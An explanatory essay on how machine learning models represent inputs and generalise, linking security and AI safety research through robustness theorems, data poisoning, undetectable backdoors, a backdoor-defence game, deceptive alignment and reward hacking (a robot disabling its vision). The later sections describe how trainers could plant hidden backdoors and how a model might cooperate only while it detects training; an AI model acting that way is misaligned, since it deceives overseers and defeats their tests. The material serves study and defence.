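# Representation and generalisation in machine learning: what security researchers and AI safety researchers share

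## Two research communities and the questions they share

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most models in use today, including those behind chatbots, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. Representation is the way a network encodes an input internally. Generalisation is how it behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

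Security researchers and AI safety researchers both study representation and generalisation. Security researchers want to know what a model has learned because an attacker can exploit it. AI safety researchers want to know because a model may do well in every test its developers ran and then fail badly in use, even without an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two fields that developed somewhat separately and with different objectives.

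### What training leaves in a network

Suppose a farmer wants software that finds cows in photographs. The developers collect ten thousand photos and label each one "cow" or "no cow". To the computer, a colour photo of 299 by 299 pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, three for every pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by its weights (the strengths of its connections), adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer outputs a score for "cow".

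The weights start out random, so the early scores are useless. Training then repeats one loop many thousands of times. The computer scores a few dozen photos and computes the loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines training as a process that repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples.

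Nothing in that loop defines a cow. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on pasture, and few of the other photos show pasture, then green texture predicts the label about as well as horns and legs do, and weights that respond to it lower the loss just as fast. The finished program may mostly detect grass, and its developers cannot tell from its score on their own photos, because grass and cows appear together in them.

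To find out, they would have to look inside the network. When a photo goes in, every unit in the network produces a number, its activation. The list of activations for a photo is the network's learned representation of it. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes and uses, whether or not a human would notice it. Green texture is a feature of this detector, and some faint pixel pattern that nobody has a word for may be one too.

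Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. Take a toy layer with three activations, in which grass has the direction (1, 0, 1) and cow shape the direction (0, 1, 0). Let the final score be the sum of the first two activations, and let the program report a cow whenever the score exceeds 1. A cow in a meadow, with grass at strength 2 and cow shape at strength 0.5, gives the activations (2, 0.5, 2) and a score of 2.5, which is correct. The same cow on a beach gives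 (0, 0.5, 0), a score of 0.5, and the program misses it. An empty meadow gives (2, 0, 2) and scores 2, so the program reports a cow that is not there. The network does encode cow shape in this example; the final score just gives grass most of the say.

The failure of image classifiers to recognise cows on beaches is a real example, though a small one. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial image-labelling service gave to three photos of cows. For the cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", at 0.99 confidence. For one of the two seaside photos, the top five labels were all about water, beach and the absence of people. For the other, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

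Three photos are weak evidence, and models have changed a lot in eight years, but the problem persists in newer models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) identifies the pairing of objects with backgrounds, such as zebras with grassland or sharks with water, as a dominant source of misleading correlations in models that match images to text. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that answer questions about images may still rely on the background when evidence of the object is absent or ambiguous.

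### Which new inputs?

Whether the cow detector "generalises" depends on which new photos one has in mind.

The new images might come from the same farm and cameras as the training images, but on other days. Developers measure performance on such images by setting aside a random part of their collection before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. Relying on grass does no harm in this test and probably helps.

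Or they might come from a different source, and then the question is about out-of-distribution generalisation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "out-of-distribution" for data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. By that definition, pictures of the same farm under snow are out-of-distribution. Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It got 19.06% of new pictures wrong at camera sites it had trained on, and 41.04% wrong at other sites in the same region. Shortcuts like grass don't fully explain the gap, because the error still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%, after they cropped each picture to the animal. To test at familiar sites, they trained on even days and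 tested on odd ones, because a single cut-off date would have mixed in the change of seasons.

Somebody may also pick the photo in order to cause an error. Suppose the detector gets a photo right, and a researcher chooses a set of allowed changes to it, for instance that every colour value may move by at most one per cent of its range. The detector fails the test if a single photo in that set fools it, even if billions of others do not. Worst-case behaviour is what the model does on the most damaging input in the set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed only small shifts in each pixel value, as a stand-in for changes that a person would not notice, and left richer notions of similarity to future work. A cow under a blanket is outside that set, so a result about the set does not show whether the detector would recognise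 her.

### Average risk and robust risk

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, and $D$ for the source of the data. The average risk is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average loss over photos that arrive at random from $D$. Ordinary training looks for weights that make this small, using the collected photos to stand in for $D$. The formula for out-of-distribution performance is the same, with another source in place of $D$. In practice, though, the developers usually have no sample from that source and may not know what it will be.

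The robust risk puts an attacker inside the average:

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of changes, one for every number in the photo, $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. In the one-per-cent example, the size of $\delta$ is its largest single entry. The formula takes the damage done by the most damaging allowed change to each photo and averages it over the photos.

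Suppose the detector classifies ten photos, with a loss of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. It gets one photo wrong, and it would misclassify five of the other nine after some change within $\varepsilon$. On these ten photos, the average risk is 0.1 and the robust risk is 0.6. The robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change, is 0.4. Robust risk can never be lower than average risk, because making no change is always allowed.

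The formula is also less pessimistic than it looks, because it takes the worst change for each photo but still averages over photos. An attacker who can choose the photo as well will pick one of the six.

Adversarial training means choosing the weights that minimise the robust risk:

$$\min_\theta\; R_\varepsilon(\theta)$$

This is still the standard way to write it; *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) uses the same objective. Mądry and colleagues read the formula as two nested problems, with the attacker solving the inner maximum and the trainer the outer minimum. In practice the computer alternates between them. It takes a photo and changes each pixel value slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back within that limit. It repeats both steps several times, then updates the weights using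 the altered photo and its original label, "cow".

If the robust risk is zero, no allowed change can fool the model on photos from $D$, which is a much stronger claim than a good test score. But it is hard to know whether the risk is zero, because the attack used in training finds a damaging change without any guarantee that it is the most damaging one. The loss it reaches is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from many random points and repeatedly reached similar losses, which is reassuring, but they acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

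Adversarial training does not directly discourage a detector from relying on grass either, because shifting each colour value by one per cent cannot turn sand into pasture. A detector could have a very low robust risk on farm photos and still miss every cow on a beach.

### Rare failures, by chance and by search

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 random inputs, each independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-0.0001)^n$, which is about 9.5% for 1,000 inputs, 63% for 10,000, and above 99.99% for 100,000. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 random inputs will therefore most likely see no failures, release it, and encounter the failure once the public has sent in enough queries, even if no one intends any harm.

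An attacker can search for failures instead of waiting for them to happen by chance. Once he finds an input that makes the model fail, he can send it again, and it will work every time if the model always gives the same answer. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to trigger at will a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times. Even with random guessing, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means the first failure takes 10,000 tries on average, which is little work for a script. Methods that use the model's loss, as in adversarial training, need far fewer tries.

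The failure rate alone does not determine how much an attacker can do, though. A failure too rare to find by guessing might still be easy to find by gradient ascent on the loss, or no known method might find it. Mądry and colleagues compare their approach to modern cryptography, which guarantees security only against adversaries with limited computing power. "Worst case" in an experimental paper therefore usually means the worst case that a particular search found.

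### Attacks, and failures without an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly changed so that a model errs where a human would not, such as a cow photo with a faint overlay of noise that the detector labels "no cow". A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Both are designed to make a model fail, but a jailbreak need not resemble any innocent input. The attacker can use almost any text, so the set of allowed inputs can't be defined by a small distance $\varepsilon$ from an original.

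Other attacks happen earlier, during training. Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to the training data to change the resulting model. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the input; Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a square of white pixels. A cattle thief could slip enough photos of cows with a white square on the flank, all labelled "no cow", into the developers' collection. The resulting detector could work normally on other cows but miss any cow with a white sticker on its flank. Ordinary testing would not expose this, because the test photos contain no stickers.

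Misalignment is a gap between what a model's behaviour aims at and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise without an attacker. One way it arises is reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the objective it was given, but in a way its designers did not want. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose objective is an environment free of messes, and which disables its own vision so that it finds none.

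The robot and the grass detector went wrong for different reasons. The robot's objective was faulty, since "see no mess" was a poor substitute for "clean up". Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification. The detector's objective was fine, but its training examples could not separate cows from pasture, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. When a system that pursues goals fails in the same way, learning a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in other situations, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

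### With an adversary and without

As a working description, security research assumes an intelligent adversary who studies the system and changes tactics when the defence changes. Safety research mostly assumes no adversary and deals with accidents, badly chosen objectives and unfamiliar conditions. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check for errors caused by noise. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can compute a new one for the altered version. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

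Whether researchers assume an attacker affects what they count as success. Suppose a filter cuts a chatbot's harmful answers to ordinary users from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. To a safety researcher worried about accidents, that is a large gain. A security researcher will want to see an adaptive attack, a test in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, and one success may be enough for her to reject the filter. Qi and colleagues think both judgements can be right about the same filter, and they object to critics who dismiss a safety measure because somebody broke it. They also object to sceptics who dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice people extract from chatbots is naive and impractical. From a security point of view, the broken refusal is already a failure, however poor the advice is.

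In the farm example, a security researcher might worry that a thief will cover the grass, while a safety researcher might worry about the first snowfall. Both would need to find out that the detector relies on the grass.

The working description needs the word "mostly" because some safety work, particularly on catastrophic risks, now assumes adversaries too, and many troublesome inputs come from users who are only curious or amusing themselves. Researchers also disagree about where the boundary lies. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse as a safety matter, while Lin and colleagues would divide the two fields strictly by intent.

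## What has been proved about robustness, hidden behaviour and unmeasured goals

A theorem can cover every input, every classifier or every training method, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions, which usually describe a situation much simpler than recognising a cow in a photo. Researchers have proved theorems about small input changes that fool a classifier, behaviour that a dishonest trainer hides in a model, and requirements that nobody measured.

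### Accuracy built on weak evidence

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak features, which are noisy numbers with a slight lean towards the label:

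$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

This notation means that each weak feature is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

Suppose the strong feature has the right sign 95% of the time, and there are 900 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$. Each weak feature has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 divides the noise by $\sqrt{900} = 30$, so the average has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that ignores the strong feature therefore beats one that relies on it alone.

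If an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.2, he can push each weak feature 0.2 away from the label. This changes the mean of the average to $-0.1y$, and the classifier is then right about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can shrink the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 in magnitude but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time.

A cleverer mixture of the two does not escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

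$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can move each feature by $2\eta$ or more. For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can keep at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can keep at most 76%.

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label. In ordinary data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 5% of inputs, and in those cases the weak ones are right. Under attack, they contradict each other in 95% of inputs, and there the strong one is right. No classifier can tell whether the attack caused a given contradiction, so it has to treat all contradictions alike. If it follows the strong feature in a fifth of them, it loses one percentage point of ordinary accuracy (a fifth of 5%) and gains 19 points under attack (a fifth of 95%).

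More data does not help, because the conflict would remain even for someone who knew the distribution exactly. The training objective does matter. Suppose the weak features are a little stronger, with $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ (if their mean is 0.1, this requires at least 1,600 of them). A common kind of linear classifier with ordinary training then gets above 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and below 1% under attack. With adversarial training, the same classifier gets accuracy $p$ on both.

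The model is constructed so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the strong feature were always right, the bound would disappear. The obvious objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below classifiers on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore brittle features, and that a classifier may rely on such features even where a perfect classifier exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether photographs contain features like these and how much robust accuracy real classifiers achieve.

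### How many examples robustness takes

A robust and accurate classifier may exist but be hard to find. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, one centred at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ has a size of about 1, and the noise may be several times larger.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, with a signal of 1 in each and noise with standard deviation 5. A learner keeps one labelled example as a template. To classify a new input, it multiplies the input by the template coordinate by coordinate and takes the sign of the sum. For a positive input the sum averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the sign is nearly always right. One noisy example is enough because the weak signal in each coordinate adds up.

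An attacker who may shift every coordinate by 0.25 can move each one against the sign of the template's entry. Because the template is mostly noise, its entries are large, about 4 in size on average, so the attack lowers the sum by roughly 10,000 and accuracy falls to about 50%. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the template drops to 1, the same attack lowers the sum by only about 2,900, and the classifier remains almost perfect.

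Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can require more examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the learning method and however much computing power it has. In their model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy at any dimension $d$, while robust accuracy against shifts of size $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling $d$ therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robust accuracy.

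The proof starts from what a learner can know after $n$ examples. Given those examples, new positive inputs form a cloud around a centre $z$, and new negative inputs form a cloud around $-z$. When $n$ is small, the entries of $z$ are small too, because the examples reveal little about $\theta$. If no entry exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract $z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two clouds then coincide, and no classifier can do better than chance.

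The attacker in this proof applies one fixed shift to each class, without using any knowledge of the classifier. The bound therefore also covers a change in the data source that happens to shift the classes in the same way. On the farm, it would apply both to a thief's overlay and to a new camera that happened to shift the colours in the wrong direction.

The need for extra data depends heavily on the kind of data, though. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. A classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value, which undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Rounding also cut the number of examples a network needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos.

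Some of the extra examples needed for robust generalisation can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions stay the same under allowed changes to the input, which can be checked without labels. They proved that with enough unlabelled inputs, robust generalisation can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. However, more data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, according to *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020).

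### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Other theorems do not depend on how a model is trained and rely instead on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1.0 and 1.3, a point lies on. They proved a bound on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, and the bound depends only on the classifier's error rate, whatever the type of model.

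The bound on the distance to the nearest error is surprisingly small in high dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.01, so nearly the whole surface lies within a few hundredths of any equator. To keep its errors as far as possible from all other points, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface begins only 0.023 above the equator. So with a 1% error rate, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.023, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

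Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did not need the classifier to make errors to begin with. A classifier on the sphere divides the surface among the classes, and at least one class gets no more than half. The other labels then cover at least half, and a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, implies that the points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of them cover at least as much as the points within $\varepsilon$ of a half sphere, which is almost everything. For a random point of the small class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a step of at most $\varepsilon$ reaches another label, is at least

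$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $V_c$ is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. For $n = 10{,}001$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a class spread evenly over half the sphere ($V_c = 2$), the bound covers all but about five points in a million.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved a limit on how robust a classifier can be on images that a generative model produces from random Gaussian numbers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the idea behind such proofs. If a space like the one these numbers are drawn from is divided into a few sizeable parts, most points will be close to a part other than their own.

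The weakest assumption is that the data are spread out. If the class in the example occupied one millionth of the sphere, $V_c$ would be a million, so the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing. Photographs are far more concentrated than that. Shafahi and colleagues have a similar bound for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, in which the density is multiplied by $e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 10$, about 2% of the greatest possible distance between two 299-by-299 photos, that factor is about $10^{-275}$. But if cow photos filled a region half as wide as the whole space along each of its 268,203 axes, their density would be at least $2^{268{,}203}$, a number with more than 80,000 digits. The bound would then be useless for cow photos, though that would not show they were safe. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the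 data matters more than the number of dimensions.

The bound is also weak for the changes researchers study most. If an attacker can change each pixel value by one per cent of its range, the factor is about 16, and the bound is useless even for perfectly spread-out data.

The results also depend on how an adversarial example is defined. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the point truly belongs to another class. Other theorems count only errors, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains, so they apply only to classifiers that misclassify some region of the input space. On the two spheres, a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre makes no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a robust classifier there,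 although standard networks struggle. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the networks are at fault, since the classes differ only in radius. They also object that the limits on robustness proved by Fawzi and colleagues apply to human vision as much as to machines, so they cannot explain why people recognise images that fool a network.

Real classifiers show some of the predicted geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the error rate on noisy images to predict the distance to the nearest error. In two comparisons, the predicted distances were 0.081 and 0.246, and attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189. The predictions have the right order of magnitude, for a classifier that does make errors in noise. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates the concentration of a particular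 data distribution, because it limits the robustness of any model on that task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, partly because real data may lie near a much smaller, structured surface.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The geometric theorems concern weaknesses that nobody planted, whereas *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest trainer who plants one. For example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits, without the bank noticing.

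One construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check with a public key. The company adds a check that runs beside the original classifier and reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the classifier's output with whatever the company wants. In the cow detector, a thief could hide the signature in the last digit of some of the colour values, where nobody would see it.

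Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, and nobody can efficiently produce one without the secret key. The backdoored classifier therefore has practically the same test score as the original, and no efficient search can find an input on which the two differ. Even someone who has collected many triggered inputs can't make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption. But somebody who reads the classifier's code may well notice the signature check.

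The backdoor in their other construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The construction applies to small networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the classification. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from honest ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers have used to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Because the key is the change itself, anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can trigger all others.

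The result also limits what anyone can certify about robustness. If a training method always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that classifier, then there is a second classifier in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test can tell the two apart, so someone who receives one of them cannot efficiently check whether it is the robust one.

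Defences that skip detection have gaps of their own:

- The client can demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but must also control the random numbers, and this only works when the client already knows how the training should go.
- Further training of the delivered model may change nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that gradient steps leave it exactly as it was.
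- Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input neutralises small triggers, provided the client knows how large a trigger can be. A trainer who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the hidden-direction construction a proof of concept. It covers shallow networks whose first layer stays random, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive if training continued. Whether backdoors in language models survive continued training is a question for experiments.

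### When a defender can win

Goldwasser and colleagues mostly ask whether a client can tell that a model has a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job, which is to judge one suspicious input when it arrives. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, and defined the problem as a game:

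1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs $D$ and an honest function $f$ from a given class of functions.
2. The trigger $x^*$ is a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a fresh random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger. He sees the full description of the function and must decide which pair he has.

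The trigger is random so that the attacker does not know it when he chooses $f$. If he did, he could pick an "honest" function that behaves oddly at the trigger and create $f^*$ by removing the oddity. The defender could not tell which function had been altered.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is $1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)$, or one half, by guessing, if that is higher. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of altered inputs and $\Theta$ omits a constant factor. The defender can win with probability close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

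The defender relearns the function and takes a vote. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000. The defender draws about 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input from these examples alone. Each batch has just under a 20% chance of including an altered input, so he repeats the procedure with new batches and takes the majority prediction. If it contradicts the function's answer, he reports a backdoor. The bound in the proof gives him about a 98.5% chance of winning. If the backdoor affected one input in 1,000, he could use only about 200 examples per batch to keep the chance of including an altered input under 20%. That is too few for a class this flexible, and the proof would guarantee nothing better than a guess.

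That learning method takes exponential time. When a class has an efficient learning method, the same procedure gives an efficient defence, and some classes, such as decision trees, have a much faster one. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. For inputs made of random bits, a leaf 30 questions deep receives one input in a billion. If the backdoor affects no more than $2^{-60}$ of inputs, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 deep in either the honest tree or the altered one. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, about one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. The defender therefore only needs to flag a suspicious input if it goes unusually deep.

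No efficient defence exists at the other extreme, the class of all reasonably small circuits, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to compute random-looking bits. The altered function gives the opposite bit at the trigger, and its copy of the key works for every input except the trigger. Without the full key, the right and wrong bits at the trigger look equally random, so the defender does no better than guessing at random.

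Christiano and colleagues study the game because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, $f$ is the cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which $f^*$ stops cooperating. They point out that the analogy is imperfect, because the trigger in deceptive alignment is not chosen at random and the behaviour arises from the architecture and the training data. Relearning the function is therefore a doubtful remedy, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

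They put more hope in "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a function computes its answer, as the depth check does for trees. But they have few examples, and one simple method, looking for parts of a formula that receive a rare combination of inputs, fails. Their colleague Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every part receives every combination at least one time in eight. Developers who worry about deceptive alignment can examine the whole training process, including the data. This may help, since a defender who had the full key in the circuit proof could easily spot the trigger.

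### Alignment as generalisation to unseen requirements

A model can also fail without any trigger, because its developers never measured something they cared about. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) treats this as a sampling problem. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples from the same source. One of its illustrations is a cow detector that fails on sand.

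Instead of a single objective, they assume a large population $T$ of requirements. Each requirement $t$ has its own loss, its own source of examples and a threshold $\tau_t$ for the highest acceptable average loss, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. If $r_t(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on requirement $t$, the risk over a set of requirements $Q$ is

$$R(h;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[\max(r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\big]$$

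Doing better than the threshold earns nothing, so very good results on easy requirements cannot make up for a failure elsewhere. The misalignment gap is the risk over the whole population minus the risk over the requirements used in training:

$$G(h) = R(h;T) - R(h;T_{\mathrm{tr}})$$

Suppose every requirement on the cow detector allows 5% errors, and the detector meets all the requirements used in training. In the population, one requirement in five is about beaches and similar settings, where the detector errs 55% of the time. The error on each of these requirements exceeds the threshold by 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. Since they make up a fifth of the population, the gap is 0.05. A small gap proves alignment only if the risk on the training requirements is also small, because a model that fails equally everywhere has a gap of zero.

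Their Theorem 1 states how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. The evaluator draws

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

fresh requirements from the population and $N$ at random from the training requirements, and scores the model on $k = \lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$ new examples for each. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, $8\ln 80$ is 35.06, so the evaluator needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples each. With the training requirements included, that makes 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

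The proof adds up two sources of error. First, the sample may by chance contain too many easy or hard requirements. With 3,506 requirements, a standard inequality limits this error to 0.025. Second, testing each requirement on only a few examples biases the average upward. A model exactly at a threshold will sometimes appear to exceed it, and because the squared excess is never negative, results below the threshold don't offset these. With 10 examples per requirement, this bias is at most 1/40, or 0.025. Each of the two estimated risks is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the estimated difference between them is within 0.1 of the true difference.

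With an error of 0.1, this test could not tell the detector that fails a fifth of its requirements badly, which has a gap of 0.05, from one with a gap of zero. An error of 0.02 would be small enough, but it takes 87,641 fresh requirements and about 8.8 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an estimator for which the number of examples needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^3$, and prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. The number of fresh requirements must also grow with $1/\epsilon^2$.

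A pass-or-fail version needs far fewer examples. To certify that at most 10% of requirements exceed their thresholds by more than 0.1, again with a failure probability of 0.05, an evaluator needs 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples, and the model must pass all 60. The detector from the example would almost certainly fail, since the chance that none of the 60 is about beaches is around one in 650,000. A good model that sits right on a threshold might also fail by chance.

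These guarantees need no assumption about how the developers built the model, but they hold only for a defined population of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua admit that choosing a population that captures what people want remains unsolved, and that a population with many near-duplicates could leave out important matters. They suggest an AI system might write the requirements, though it could share blind spots with the model it tests. The model must also stay fixed, and developers who use the results to change it need fresh requirements or a more careful analysis.

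Their training method repeatedly gives more weight to requirements that the current models fail, and returns a random mixture of the resulting models. They prove that the mixture meets every training requirement if some single model could meet them all by a margin and each round of training comes close enough to the best possible result. The main question they leave open is how many training requirements are needed before success carries over to unseen ones.

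### What each proof assumes about the adversary

The theorems differ most in who or what chooses the hard case.

| Work | Who or what chooses the hard case | Limit on the choice | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | An attacker who alters each input | A small shift in every feature | Every classifier on one invented task |
| Schmidt and colleagues | An attacker with one fixed shift per class | A small shift in every coordinate | Every learner with too few examples |
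| Gilmer and colleagues | Nobody; the nearest error counts | None on distance; the theorem bounds it | Every classifier that errs on the sphere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Nobody; any nearby point with another label counts | A small distance | Every classifier on spread-out data |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The trainer, who holds a secret key | The model must pass every efficient test | Every efficient inspector without the key |
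| Christiano and colleagues | A random draw for the trigger, then an attacker | Few altered inputs | A defender who sees the suspicious input |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Independent random draws | A fixed population of requirements | One finished model |

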